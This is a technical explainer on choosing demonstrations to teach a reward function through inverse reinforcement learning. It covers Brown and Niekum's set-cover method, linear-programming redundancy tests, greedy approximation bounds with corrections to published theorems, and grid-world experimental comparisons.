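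Even with good samples, the teacher could stop too early, because a missing constraint may remove only a tiny part of the remaining region. To decide when to stop, the teacher only needs to know whether a constraint would remove anything, not how much. A linear program, which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints, can test this without random samples. The set-cover method uses this test to find the non-redundant constraints before it chooses any demonstrations.

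## Choosing demonstrations by covering the non-redundant constraints

Given a list of items and several groups that each contain some of them, the set cover problem is to pick as few groups as possible that together contain every item. Brown and Niekum turned the choice of demonstrations into a set cover problem. The items are the non-redundant constraints of the policy's behavioural equivalence class (BEC), and each group consists of the constraints that one demonstration reveals. They named their algorithm Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT).

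1. Find the policy that is optimal under the true reward weights.
2. Compute the feature counts of every action under that policy.
3. In every state, subtract the feature counts of each alternative from those of the best action. Each difference is the normal of one half-space constraint, meaning the vector perpendicular to its boundary.
4. Scale every normal to length 1, then drop duplicates and zeros.
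5. Remove the redundant constraints by linear programming. The rest form the list to cover.
6. From each permitted start state, follow the policy for a fixed number of steps to generate one or more candidate trajectories, and work out the constraints that each one reveals.
7. Add the trajectory that covers the most uncovered constraints on the list, and repeat this step until none remain.

Only the last step loops over demonstrations. By then, the teacher already knows exactly which non-redundant constraints the demonstrations must cover, a set the volume method never computes.

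### Building the list

As before, the feature counts of a state under the policy, μ(s), come from linear equations:

μ(s) = φ(s) + γ × (the expected μ of the next state).

Each is a Bellman equation, which normally links a state's value to the values of the states that follow it, but here features replace rewards. One more step of the same formula gives the counts for an action, μ(s, a).

On the six-cell grid, we can solve the equations by hand, working backwards from the terminal cell, which has a white count of 1. The white count is 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 in the bottom left cell, 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71 in the bottom middle, 3.439 in the bottom right and 4.095 in the top right. The grey counts along this route are all zero.

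In the top right cell, the policy moves down, which has counts of (4.095, 0). Moving left through the grey cell has counts of (1.81, 0.9), and bumping into a wall has counts of (4.686, 0). Subtracting each alternative's counts from those for moving down gives two different normals, (2.285, −0.9) and (−0.590, 0).

The length of a normal doesn't affect its constraint, because multiplying both sides of an inequality by a positive number doesn't change its solutions. Scaled to unit length, the two normals are (0.930, −0.366) and (−1, 0). Twelve of the grid's fifteen constraints have normals in the direction of (−1, 0), with lengths between 0.59 and 2.79. Scaling makes these twelve identical, which leaves four distinct constraints.

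| Unit normal | Constraint | Cells it comes from | After step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | w0 ≤ 0 | All five | Stays |
| (0.930, −0.366) | w1 ≤ 2.539·w0 | Top right | Stays |
| (0.707, −0.707) | w1 ≤ w0 | Bottom middle | Goes |
| (0.100, −0.995) | w1 ≤ 0.1·w0 | Top middle (grey) | Goes |

### Testing one constraint

To test whether a constraint n·w ≥ 0 is redundant, the teacher removes it and looks for weights that satisfy all the other constraints but violate it. The teacher does this by solving a linear program that minimizes n·w subject to the other constraints. If the minimum is 0, no such weights exist, so the constraint is redundant.

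If n·w can fall below 0, it can fall without limit, because multiplying w by a large number violates no other constraint. The linear program then has no minimum. Fukuda (2004), in *Is there any efficient algorithm to remove redundant inequalities*, avoids this by loosening the tested constraint instead of removing it, which here means adding n·w ≥ −1 to the linear program. The minimum is then 0 if the constraint is redundant and −1 if it is not.

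On the grid, take the constraint 2.539·w0 − w1 ≥ 0. The weights (−1, −1.539) satisfy the other three constraints but give −2.539 + 1.539 = −1, so this constraint stays. For w0 − w1 ≥ 0, no such weights exist, because

w0 − w1 = (2.539·w0 − w1) + 1.539·(−w0),

and the two constraints that stay make both terms on the right zero or positive. This is the general pattern. A constraint is redundant exactly when we can build its normal by adding up non-negative multiples of the other normals.

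Brown and Niekum go through the list once and delete each redundant constraint as soon as they find it. Immediate deletion matters when two constraints each follow from the other. Both pass the test for redundancy, so marking all the redundant constraints first and then deleting them together would remove both. One pass is enough because deleting a redundant constraint leaves the region unchanged, so a constraint that was necessary before the deletion is still necessary after it.

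The list can become very short. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (Bharti, Wright and colleagues, 2023) describes a game with 15,624 possible boards, each with six slots that are either empty or hold one of four kinds of diamond. The player must pick the diamond with the most edges, or the rightmost of these if several tie. The learner copies the teacher's choices using a linear score with two features, the slot number and the number of edges.

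Only two constraints are non-redundant. The weight on the slot number must be positive, so that the rightmost of several diamonds with the same number of edges ranks highest. The weight on edges must be more than five times the weight on the slot number, so that a diamond in slot 1 ranks above a diamond in slot 6 that has one fewer edge. Two boards, one for each constraint, teach the whole rule. For learners of this kind, Bharti and colleagues prove that if the target policy has no ties, a lesson succeeds exactly when it covers every non-redundant constraint.

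### Covering the list and stopping

On the six-cell grid, the list has two constraints. The trajectory from the top right covers both, and every other trajectory covers only w0 ≤ 0. The set-cover method therefore picks that first trajectory and stops, as the volume method does.

The teacher scores a candidate by matching its normals against the list, without sampling weights or estimating volume. It also has no threshold to tune, because it stops once the chosen demonstrations cover every constraint on the list. As with the volume method, the teacher never has to run the learner's inverse reinforcement learning algorithm.

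The method terminates if each constraint on the list has at least one candidate that covers it. Every round covers at least one new constraint, so there can be no more rounds than constraints. Brown and Niekum prove termination by noting that the lesson must be complete once the teacher has shown every optimal state-action pair.

This proof assumes that the teacher can show every such pair, but the algorithm lists constraints from all states and draws candidates only from permitted start states. If every episode on the grid must start in the bottom row, no trajectory can reveal w1 ≤ 2.539·w0, and the published loop, which continues while any constraint is uncovered, would run forever. Ties can have the same effect. If two actions tie in a state and the teacher generates ten random trajectories from there, the chance that all ten begin with the same action is 1 in 512. A constraint that only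 the other action reveals may then be missing from the candidates.

The teacher could end the loop when no candidate covers anything new, but the chosen demonstrations could then teach the learner little. If trajectories start only in the bottom row, each covers just one constraint on the list, w0 ≤ 0, so the teacher might pick the one from the bottom left and leave half the box of possible weights. It is better to build the list from the constraints that the candidates can reveal, as Larian and colleagues do. The non-redundant constraints are then w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ w0, and a single trajectory from the bottom middle or bottom right covers both.

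Brown and Niekum suggest something similar for continuous state spaces, where a teacher cannot list every state. The teacher would sample trajectories, then use them both to build the list of constraints and as candidate demonstrations. The method then always terminates, but the lesson covers only the constraints found in the sample.

A complete list may also be insufficient if the candidates are single state-action pairs, because the learner may not know how the teacher would continue. On the grid, the method would stop after one pair, the move down from the top right. But a learner that plans its own continuation could still accept any weights with w0 > 0 and w1 ≤ w0, which fill 37.5% of the box.

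### When the greedy choice takes too many demonstrations

Covering the whole list guarantees that nothing is missing, but the greedy choice may use more demonstrations than necessary. Suppose the list has six constraints and the teacher has three candidates:

- A reveals constraints 1, 2 and 3.
- B reveals constraints 4, 5 and 6.
- C reveals constraints 1, 2, 4 and 5.

| Round | A would add | B would add | C would add | Choice |
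|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | C |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | A (equal with B) |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | B |

The teacher gives three demonstrations, although A and B alone would cover every constraint. It picks C first because C covers the most constraints, but C misses one constraint in each half of the list, and no single candidate covers both.

A small environment can produce exactly this cover. A, B and C are start states, and every action leads directly to a terminal cell. One of these cells has a star and the features (0, 0, 1). The other six have the features (−cos θ, −sin θ, 0), with θ = 60°, 120° and so on up to 360°. With true weights of (0, 0, 1), the agent always goes to the star. Rejecting one of the other cells then gives the constraint

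w1·cos θ + w2·sin θ + w3 ≥ 0.

The six constraints enclose a cone with six equal sides, so none is redundant. From A, the agent can reach the star and the first three of the other cells. From B and C, it can reach the cells that match their constraints. Each demonstration is a single state-action pair. Bharti and colleagues arrange constraints around a circle in almost the same way to prove that optimal teaching is NP-hard for their learners.

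In this example, the teacher could drop C after choosing A and B, because together they reveal every constraint that C does. But this does not always work. Suppose there are 14 constraints in two rows of seven, and one candidate covers each row. Three other candidates cover the first four columns, the next two and the last one. The greedy teacher first picks the candidate that covers four columns, because it covers eight constraints and a row covers only seven. It then picks the one that covers two columns, which adds four new constraints, while a row would add three. Finally, it picks the last column. It has used three demonstrations instead of two, and cannot drop any of them.

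The choice can also change if some demonstrations are more burdensome than others. Brown and Niekum mention that their approach extends to such cases, such as when a demonstration is dangerous for the teacher. A natural rule is to give each demonstration a weight that reflects its burden, then pick the candidate that covers the most new constraints per unit of weight. If C in the first example has weight 2 and A and B each have weight 1, C covers two constraints per unit while A and B each cover three, so the greedy teacher finds the best lesson.

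In practice, greedy covers may often be close to the smallest, and in theory they are larger by at most a logarithmic factor. Bharti and colleagues tested greedy cover on 12 versions of a task whose smallest teaching sets they knew, and it found a smallest set every time. But this task is unusually easy for a greedy teacher. State s reveals s constraints, evenly spaced around a circle, so state 6 reveals everything that states 2 and 3 do. Every state in the smallest set reveals at least one constraint that no other state does, so any complete lesson must include it. Every state outside the set has a multiple that adds more new constraints than it does, and once the teacher has chosen that multiple, the state adds none. The greedy teacher therefore never chooses a state outside the smallest set.

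### Matching constraints with rounded numbers

The method compares normals when it removes duplicates and when it scores candidates. Both comparisons need a tolerance, because rounding can make two normals that should be identical differ in the last few digits.

If the tolerance is too strict, the program may treat copies of the same constraint as different. The linear programs then delete all but one copy, and a trajectory counts as covering the constraint only if it reveals that copy, which can make the lesson longer. A tolerance that is too loose is worse, because the program may merge two different constraints and leave out one that the learner needs.

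Scaling can also magnify errors. Suppose two actions lead through identical terrain for 100 steps before their features differ. At γ = 0.9, the difference in their feature counts may have a length of only about 0.9¹⁰⁰, or 0.000027. A program that treats anything shorter than 0.0001 as zero would discard this constraint, even though it may be non-redundant. If the program keeps it, scaling the normal to length 1 multiplies any error by about 38,000. An error of one millionth in the feature counts then becomes about 0.04, which would tilt the boundary noticeably and might even exclude the true weights. The teacher can reduce this risk by solving the equations for the feature counts directly, instead of approximating them step by step and stopping early.

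### Ties allow several minimal lists

Unlike the volume method, the set-cover method does not stop early when a tie makes the BEC flat. The list of constraints still defines the whole BEC, so a lesson that covers the list is complete, though it may be longer than necessary.

Suppose there are two reward weights, x and y, and the policy gives four constraints: x ≥ 0, x ≤ 0, y ≥ 0 and x + y ≥ 0. The first two come from a tie and together require x = 0. The other two are then equivalent, although their normals point in different directions. Each is redundant as long as the other remains, so the linear programs delete whichever they test first and keep the other.

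Suppose trajectory P reveals x ≥ 0, x ≤ 0 and y ≥ 0, while trajectory Q reveals only x + y ≥ 0. P alone defines the BEC. If the non-redundant list contains y ≥ 0, the teacher picks only P. If it contains x + y ≥ 0 instead, P covers only two of the three constraints, so the teacher adds Q even though Q adds no information. The number of demonstrations therefore depends on the order in which the program tests the constraints for redundancy.

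This cannot happen if the BEC has an interior. Schrijver (1981) notes that a polyhedron has only one minimal list of inequalities, up to scaling, exactly when it is full-dimensional, meaning it has an interior. *HV-symmetric polyhedra and bipolarity* (Avis, 2024) gives a well-known example that is not full-dimensional, the travelling salesman polytope, which has more than one standard description.

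Even the number of constraints that remain can vary. The four constraints x ≥ 0, x ≤ 0, y ≥ 0 and y ≤ 0 require x = 0 and y = 0, but so do the three constraints x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and x + y ≤ 0. Neither list has a redundant constraint. If the program starts with all five distinct constraints, the order in which it tests them determines whether three or four remain.

In *Redundancies in Linear Systems with two Variables per Inequality*, Fukuda and Szedlák (2016) handle flat regions by first finding the inequalities that always hold with equality. They use these equations to eliminate variables, then test the remaining inequalities for redundancy in the smaller space. In the example with P and Q, substituting x = 0 turns both y ≥ 0 and x + y ≥ 0 into y ≥ 0, so the program treats them as the same constraint.

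A teacher would still have to decide which demonstrations establish the equations, and different combinations of inequalities can do this. The teacher could instead count a constraint as covered whenever it follows from the chosen demonstrations, which a linear program can test. P would then count as covering x + y ≥ 0.

Under this rule, however, a trajectory can add more coverage after another has been chosen than before, so the usual guarantee for greedy cover, which requires diminishing returns, doesn't apply. For example, if one trajectory reveals only the tie and another reveals only y ≥ 0, neither alone implies x + y ≥ 0, but together they do. Breaking ties consistently, as described for the volume method, avoids this problem because it gives the BEC an interior.

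### Every constraint counts the same

The set-cover method gives a candidate demonstration one point for each new constraint, however much of the reward space that constraint removes. This affects how many demonstrations the teacher uses and, only if the lesson ends early, what the learner knows by then.

Suppose a policy with three reward weights has five non-redundant constraints. Trajectory P reveals three of them:

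- w3 ≥ 0.1·w1
- w3 ≥ 0.1·w2
- w3 ≥ 0.07·(w1 + w2)

Trajectory Q reveals the other two, w1 ≥ 0 and w2 ≥ 0. The method picks P first because it covers more constraints. But the boundaries of P's constraints are almost parallel, so together they remove little more than any one of them would. P leaves about 48% of the box, while Q leaves exactly 25%. A teacher who can show only one trajectory would therefore reduce the volume much more by showing Q. If the teacher shows both, the learner ends up with the same information in either order.

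The algorithm gives no credit for constraints that are not on the list, even if they would help the learner in the meantime. On the six-cell grid, the trajectories from the bottom left and bottom right both score 1, but the first leaves 50% of the box and the second leaves 12.5%. The second also reveals w1 ≤ w0, which is redundant only once the learner has seen the constraint from the top right. Keeping all the redundant constraints on the list would give credit for this, but the teacher would then have to cover them too. In Brown and Niekum's tests, that almost quadrupled the number of state-action pairs.

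The order of the demonstrations matters in some applications of the method. An active learner chooses what to ask an expert, and Brown and Niekum use the method's sequence of demonstrations to approximate the best questions it could ask. They compare learners after each question, so the early demonstrations matter as much as the complete set. Larian and colleagues also give each new constraint equal weight, and they report the share of constraints covered as a proxy for how much the set of possible rewards has shrunk. In the example above, Q shrinks that set more than P does, even though Q covers 40% of the constraints and P covers 60%.

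A teacher that may have to stop early could combine the two methods. It would first use set cover to choose a complete lesson, then show the demonstrations in the order that reduces the volume fastest. Errors in the volume estimates would affect only the order, because the teacher would still know from the list when the lesson was complete.

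## What the approximation guarantees promise

Both papers state that greedy selection comes within a factor of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best choice. Cakmak and Lopes apply this factor to their volume score, and Brown and Niekum apply it to the number of demonstrations. Both rely on a theorem that Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher published in 1978. The theorem bounds how much a greedy teacher achieves with a fixed number of demonstrations, but not how many demonstrations a complete lesson takes. The set cover bound applies to that number, and it is weaker.

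### Diminishing returns

The 1978 theorem requires a score that is zero for an empty lesson, never falls when the teacher adds a demonstration, and is submodular. A score is submodular if adding a demonstration to a lesson never raises the score more than adding it to only part of that lesson would.

The volume removed from the box meets all three conditions. Each demonstration rules out a fixed region, but adds only the part that earlier demonstrations have not ruled out. That part never grows as the lesson gets longer. On the six-cell grid, the trajectory from the bottom right removes 87.5% of the box if the teacher shows it first, 37.5% after the trajectory from the bottom left, and nothing after the one from the top right. The same reasoning applies to the number of constraints covered, with a list of constraints in place of the box.

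### The bound for a fixed number of demonstrations

Suppose the teacher may show K demonstrations, and the best K would remove a volume V. At any point in the lesson, adding all of the best K would bring the total to at least V. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of them must close 1/K of the remaining gap by itself, and the greedy choice does at least as well. Each pick therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/K of the gap, so after K picks the greedy teacher has removed at least

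1 − (1 − 1/K)ᴷ

of V. This is 100% for one demonstration, 75% for two, 67% for five and 65% for ten. It approaches 1 − 1/e, or 63.2%, as K grows.

The same argument works if the greedy teacher shows more demonstrations than the best set contains. With twice as many, it removes at least 86% of V, and with five times as many, at least 99%.

### The bound for a complete lesson

Now suppose the teacher must cover every constraint on a list and wants to use as few demonstrations as possible. Let d be the largest number of listed constraints that any one candidate reveals. Young (2008), in *Greedy Set-Cover Algorithms*, proves that the greedy teacher needs at most H(d) times the smallest possible number, where

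H(d) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d,

which is at most 1 + ln d.

The proof gives each pick a weight of 1 and splits it equally among the constraints that the pick newly covers, so a pick that covers four new constraints gives each of them 1/4. If a demonstration from the smallest complete lesson still has i uncovered constraints, picking it would give each of them 1/i. The greedy pick covers at least as many new constraints, so it gives each one at most 1/i. As i falls from at most d to 1, the demonstration's constraints together receive at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d. Summing over all demonstrations in the smallest lesson gives the bound. The same factor holds when demonstrations differ in burden and the teacher minimizes the total burden.

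*Greedy Approximation* (Mount, 2025) derives a similar bound by tracking how many items remain uncovered. If k sets can cover all n items, each greedy pick covers at least 1/k of the items that remain. After about k·ln n picks, less than one item remains, so every item is covered.

That last step depends on counting in whole numbers, because a volume can keep shrinking without reaching its limit. As algnotes' *Set Cover / Wolsey's generalization* explains, Wolsey extended the covering bound to other submodular scores in 1982, but the simple version holds only for whole-number scores. For exact volumes, the gap argument gives at most 1 + k·ln(R/r) demonstrations, where k is the smallest number of demonstrations that removes all the removable volume, R is that volume, and r is the volume the last greedy pick removes. If the last pick removes a millionth of the box, the greedy lesson could be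 almost 14 times as long as the shortest one.

### The volume theorem has the wrong sign

Cakmak and Lopes' theorem is

G(greedy set) ≥ (1 − 1/e) · G(best set),

where G is minus the share of the box that is left. Removing the minus signs reverses the inequality, so the greedy set would have to leave at most 63% of what the best set leaves. This is impossible unless the best set leaves nothing, because no set of the same size can do better than the best one. On the six-cell grid, the best trajectory leaves 4.9% of the box, so the theorem would require the greedy teacher to leave at most 3.1%.

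The error comes from applying the 1978 theorem to a score that starts at −1 instead of zero. Cakmak and Lopes are right that G has diminishing returns, and adding 1 to it does not change that. But it does change what 63% of the score means. G + 1 is the share removed, and for this the theorem holds. In terms of the share left, the correct version is

share left by greedy ≤ 1/e + (1 − 1/e) · (share left by the best set).

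*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) gives its greedy bound in this form, with the learner's initial error instead of the full box.

The corrected guarantee is weak. If the best set leaves 0.1% of the box, a greedy set of the same size might leave 37%.

| Size of the greedy set, relative to the best set | Most that it can leave, if the best set leaves 0.1% |
|---|---|
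| The same | 36.9% |
| Twice as large | 13.6% |
| Three times as large | 5.1% |
| Five times as large | 0.8% |
| Seven times as large | 0.2% |

Every constraint's boundary passes through the centre of the box, so any single constraint removes half of it. A guarantee of 63% is not much more than that.

The greedy teacher did much better than the bound guarantees in Cakmak and Lopes' tests. In Tasks 1 and 2 it showed one trajectory, and a single greedy pick is always the best one if the estimates are accurate. In Tasks 3 and 4 it showed two trajectories, which left 3.5% and 2.7% of the box, while the bound would allow more than 25% to remain.

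In practice, the algorithm counts random samples instead of measuring volume. If it uses the same samples throughout, the corrected bound holds exactly for the share of samples left, but only approximately for the volume. The covering bound applies too, because the counts are whole numbers. With a million samples, the greedy teacher needs at most about 14 times as many demonstrations as the smallest set that removes every removable sample. But that set may be too small to teach the policy, because the samples can miss small regions.

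Cakmak and Lopes sketch their proof only for deterministic policies. If one start state allows several trajectories, their two-step selection may miss the best demonstration. They note that the bound still holds approximately, as long as each choice is nearly the best.

### Four demonstrations where two are enough

Brown and Niekum claim that the set-cover method is a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the minimum number of demonstrations that define the behavioural equivalence class (BEC). No lesson can be shorter than the minimum, so the natural reading is that the method uses at most 1/(1 − 1/e), or about 1.58, times as many demonstrations as the minimum. The greedy teacher stays within that factor in the earlier example with 14 constraints, where it used three demonstrations instead of two, but exceeds it in a larger version of the example.

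In one example, 30 constraints are arranged in two rows of 15. Two candidate demonstrations each cover one row. Four others cover the first eight columns, the next four, the next two and the last one, respectively.

| Round | New constraints from the best column candidate | New constraints from a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 15 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |

The greedy teacher picks all four column candidates, although the two rows would be enough. That is twice the minimum, and the ratio grows with the size of the example. With two rows of 1,023 constraints, the teacher picks ten demonstrations instead of two.

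The geometry of rewards allows exactly this cover. The environment from the previous section, where each start state leads directly to a star or to one of several other terminal cells, can produce it with six start states, the star and 30 other cells whose angles θ are spaced 12° apart. Brown and Niekum's factor therefore does not hold for inverse reinforcement learning or for set cover in general.

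The 1 − 1/e factor applies to the set-cover method if the teacher stops after a fixed number of demonstrations. In this example, two greedy picks cover 24 of the 30 constraints, or 80%, which is above the 75% bound for two picks. For the complete lesson, the factor is H(d). Here d is 16, so the bound allows up to six demonstrations.

In a grid with four actions, a single state-action pair reveals at most three constraints, so the factor is at most H(3), or 1.83. The teacher can reach this bound if it breaks ties badly. Suppose the smallest lesson has six pairs, each revealing three constraints that no other pair in the lesson reveals. Two other candidates each reveal one constraint from each of three pairs, together covering all six pairs. Three more candidates each reveal one further constraint from each of two pairs, again covering all six together. The teacher might pick these five candidates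 first and still need all six original pairs, for a total of 11. It could then drop the first five.

A trajectory can reveal more constraints, so its worst-case bound is higher. A trajectory of six actions, each with three rejected alternatives, can reveal 18 constraints, which gives a bound of H(18), or about 3.5. The bound is below 1.58 only if no candidate reveals more than two constraints on the list.

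Young and Mount both report that, under widely accepted assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm for set cover has an approximation factor much smaller than the greedy algorithm's, which is about ln n. If states can have any number of actions, the star environment can reproduce any set cover problem, so the same limit applies to a teacher who wants to show the whole BEC.

Brown and Niekum compare their approach to Singla and colleagues' *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify* (2014), which also uses set cover and submodularity to teach people. Its bound on the number of examples, however, includes a logarithm. In 2026, Larian and colleagues cited the 1978 theorem for their greedy covers but did not state an approximation factor.

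Even H(d) applies only to the smallest lesson that defines the BEC. Brown and Niekum's Theorem 2 is broader and covers the fewest demonstrations that bring a particular learner's policy loss below ε. That minimum can be much smaller, because the learner may guess well. In the example with 30 constraints, a learner that happened to choose the true weights after one demonstration would need no more, but the greedy teacher would still show four.

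### What the learner has to do

Covering the constraints helps only if the learner enforces them. Under what Brown and Niekum call the half-space assumption, a learner that sees action a in state s accepts only rewards for which Q(s, a) ≥ Q(s, b) for every alternative b. They argue that three kinds of learner satisfy this assumption if the demonstrations contain no errors.

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning gives each possible reward a probability that depends on how well it explains the demonstrations. The learner assumes the teacher chooses action a with probability proportional to e^(α·Q(s, a)), where α is the learner's confidence that the teacher acts optimally. As α goes to infinity, the probability of the demonstrations falls to zero under any reward that makes another action better, so the learner rules that reward out. Maximum-likelihood learners use the same formula and choose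 the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. Policy-matching learners, the third kind, look for a reward whose policy resembles the demonstrated behaviour. Brown and Niekum rely on a proof by Melo, Lopes and Ferreira that policy matching has the same solutions as the Bayesian method.

At a finite α, the learner enforces the constraints only approximately. Brown and Niekum used α = 100 in their experiments. Suppose a reward makes the demonstrated action worse than one alternative by 0.1, and all other actions much worse. Under that reward, the demonstration has a probability of about 0.00005, so the learner practically rules the reward out. If the difference is 0.01, the probability is 0.27, and the reward remains plausible. Larian and colleagues also derive their half-spaces from the limit of a perfectly rational teacher.

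The proof also does not account for the earlier problem with single state-action pairs, because its learners plan their own continuation instead of assuming the teacher's. The two continuations agree if the lesson includes every state, but a lesson that covers the list may include far fewer states.

On the six-cell grid, moving down from the top right is one pair that covers the whole list. Suppose a Bayesian learner with unlimited α initially considers all weights in the box equally likely.

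- The BEC fills 4.9% of the box. Inside it, moving down is the only best action, so the demonstration has probability 1.
- Weights with w0 > 0 and w1 < w0 fill 37.5% of the box. Under these, moving down is as good as bumping into either of the two walls, so the demonstration has probability 1/3.

No other region of positive size is consistent with the pair. Multiplying each share by its probability gives 0.049 and 0.125, so the learner assigns about 72% probability to rewards that make white cells attractive. If it acts on its average reward, about (0.36, −0.35), it will never enter the terminal cell. Theorem 2 therefore fails for this learner, although it satisfies the half-space assumption as Brown and Niekum define it.

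A maximum-likelihood learner would do better, because only weights inside the BEC give the pair probability 1. Showing the complete trajectory also solves the problem for the Bayesian learner. Some other learners, including ones that update step by step, do not enforce half-spaces.

### Rewards on the edge of the class

Even a learner that enforces every constraint in the BEC can learn a bad policy. The weights (0, −1) on the earlier six-cell grid are a counterexample to Brown and Niekum's first proposition, which states that the policy loss is zero for any non-constant reward in the BEC. Brown and Niekum argue that this follows directly from the definition of the BEC, but the definition only requires the teacher's policy to be one of the best under those weights. Other policies may be equally good under those weights and much worse under the true ones.

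Under weights (0, −1), the learner gains nothing by finishing. If the true weights are (−1, −4), its true return depends on how it breaks ties.

| Start cell | Teacher | Learner that chooses randomly among tied actions | Learner that never finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | −1.90 | −5.19 | −10 |
| Bottom middle | −2.71 | −7.24 | −10 |
| Bottom right | −3.44 | −8.37 | −10 |
| Top right | −4.10 | −8.78 | −10 |
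| Top middle (grey) | −4.90 | −9.11 | −13 |
| Average | −3.41 | −7.74 | −10.60 |

The average policy loss is 4.3 with random choices and 7.2 if the learner wanders forever.

Whether this matters depends on how the learner chooses among the remaining weights. A learner that draws them at random from the BEC has no chance of landing exactly on its boundary. A maximum-likelihood learner with unlimited α would also avoid (0, −1) after seeing the complete trajectory from the top right, because weights strictly inside the BEC give that trajectory probability 1. Under (0, −1), the four demonstrated actions are tied with two, three, two and three others, so the trajectory's probability is 1/3 × 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/144.

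A learner that uses linear programming is more at risk, because many linear programming methods return a corner of the permitted region. Within the box, the BEC of the grid is a triangle, and all three corners are bad choices. The corner (0, 0) makes every policy optimal, and (0, −1) gives the learner no reason to finish. At (−0.394, −1), the detour from the top right is exactly as good as the route through grey, and a learner that chose the grey route would lose 1.31 from that start.

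The proposition does hold strictly inside the BEC. If ties in the true reward make the BEC flat, only the inequalities that the ties do not turn into equations need to be strict. Every action the learner considers best is then also best under the true reward, so the learner can break ties in any way. Brown, Schneider and colleagues use strict inequalities in *Value Alignment Verification* (2020), which tests whether another agent's behaviour agrees with a known reward.

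A teacher cannot impose strict inequalities through demonstrations, because an optimal action may always be tied with another. The learner therefore has to avoid the boundaries on its own, for example by choosing the weights whose distance to the nearest boundary is largest relative to their length. On the six-cell grid, this gives weights in the direction (−1, −5.3), which have zero policy loss.

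## How many demonstrations and how much computing each method needs

Under the worst-case bounds, the greedy teacher's lesson could be as short as possible or several times longer than necessary. Brown and Niekum compared the two methods on random grids. The set-cover method took about a second to choose demonstrations that taught the policy almost perfectly. The volume method took minutes or hours and stopped adding demonstrations while the learner still made many mistakes.

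### The comparison on 9×9 grids

Each grid had 81 cells and eight features, with one feature active per cell. The discount factor was 0.95, and every demonstration was a single state-action pair. The volume method used between ten thousand and ten million random samples and stopped when no additional pair would lower its estimate. Brown and Niekum also tested two simpler teachers. One ran the set-cover method without removing redundant constraints, and the other drew 20 pairs at random from the optimal policy.

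All the teachers had the same kind of learner, which used Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with α = 100. It took a random walk of 10,000 steps through the possible reward weights and kept the weights that made the demonstrations most probable. Brown and Niekum then found the best policy for those weights. They measured its policy loss and the share of states in which it chose an action that was suboptimal under the true reward.

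| Teacher | State-action pairs | Policy loss | Wrong actions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume method, 10⁴ samples | 3.85 | 1.722 | 44.1% | 248 |
| Volume method, 10⁵ samples | 5.15 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 568 |
| Volume method, 10⁶ samples | 6.65 | 1.076 | 19.6% | 1,621 |
| Volume method, 10⁷ samples | 8.45 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| Set-cover method | 17.16 | 0.001 | 0.67% | 0.965 |
| Set-cover method, redundant constraints kept | 66.74 | 0.001 | 0.62% | 12.4 |
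| Random pairs | 17.70 | 0.015 | 10.1% | 0.000 |

The volume method produces short lessons because it stops before the lesson is complete. With ten thousand samples, the learner chose a wrong action in about 36 of the 81 cells, and with ten million, in about 15. After the set-cover method's lesson, the learner chose a wrong action in only about 0.5 cells per grid on average.

The volume method's lessons were too short to be complete, even with the best choice of pairs. Its longest lessons averaged 8.45 pairs, while the smallest complete lessons must average at least 9.4, unless ties made the list of constraints longer than necessary. This minimum follows from the set-cover method's average of 17.16 pairs, because with four actions the greedy cover uses at most 1.83 times as many pairs as the smallest complete cover.

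Random choice also beat the volume method. Its policy loss was 0.015, which is 37 times smaller than the volume method's best result. But the random teacher showed at least twice as many pairs, so the volume method's picks may not be worse than chance. A fair test of the picks would give both teachers the same number of pairs, and Brown and Niekum's table doesn't include that comparison.

The random and set-cover lessons each had about 17 pairs, so comparing them shows how much good selection helps. Choosing pairs by set cover instead of at random reduced wrong actions from 10.1% to 0.67% and policy loss from 0.015 to 0.001.

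The number of wrong actions can be a poor guide to policy loss. The volume method's best lessons led to less than twice as many wrong actions as random pairs did, but 37 times the loss. Each wrong action must have added much more loss on average, probably because the short lessons gave the learner little evidence about some features, while the random pairs covered most of them. Increasing the number of samples from one million to ten million hardly reduced the number of wrong actions but halved the loss.

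Keeping the redundant constraints made the lesson almost four times as long without improving it. At 66.74 pairs, the teacher was showing the right action in most of the grid. The error rate was slightly lower, but Brown and Niekum attribute this to randomness in the learner's search. This version also took 13 times as long to run, even though it skipped all the linear programs. With up to 243 constraints and 67 rounds of selection, it may have to compare pairs of normals about four million times. Removing the redundant constraints first reduces this to at most about 210,000 comparisons.

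### How far to trust the averages

Brown and Niekum state that every row is an average over 20 grids, but this cannot be true of the two set-cover rows. An average of 20 whole numbers is always a multiple of 0.05, and the pair counts in those rows, 17.16 and 66.74, are not. An earlier version of the paper gives 16.20 and 66.25 pairs for the same two teachers, which are multiples of 0.05, and its figures for the volume method are identical to the later ones. Brown and Niekum most likely reran the set-cover method on more grids. Fifty is the smallest number of grids that fits the pair counts and error rates in both rows.

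The random teacher drew 20 pairs, but its figure is 17.70, probably because the figure counts only distinct pairs. Twenty random draws from 81 cells hit about 17.8 distinct cells on average.

Neither point changes the result, because the differences between the methods are so large. In the earlier version, the set-cover method had an error rate of 0.68% and took 0.90 seconds.

The choice of learner matters more. As on the six-cell grid, single pairs can mislead a learner that averages over all the rewards it considers possible. Brown and Niekum's learner largely avoids this problem because it picks the most probable reward. The table shows that about 17 single pairs are enough for that kind of learner, but others might need complete trajectories.

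### Why ten times as many samples add only one or two pairs

Successive tenfold increases in samples made the volume method's lessons longer by 1.30, 1.50 and 1.80 pairs, so lesson length grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples.

We would expect this if the teacher stops because it runs out of samples. If each pair adds three constraints and each constraint halves the region, one-eighth of the samples remain after each pair. Ten thousand samples would then fall to one after 4.4 pairs, and ten million after 7.8. The measured lessons had 3.85 and 8.45 pairs, respectively.

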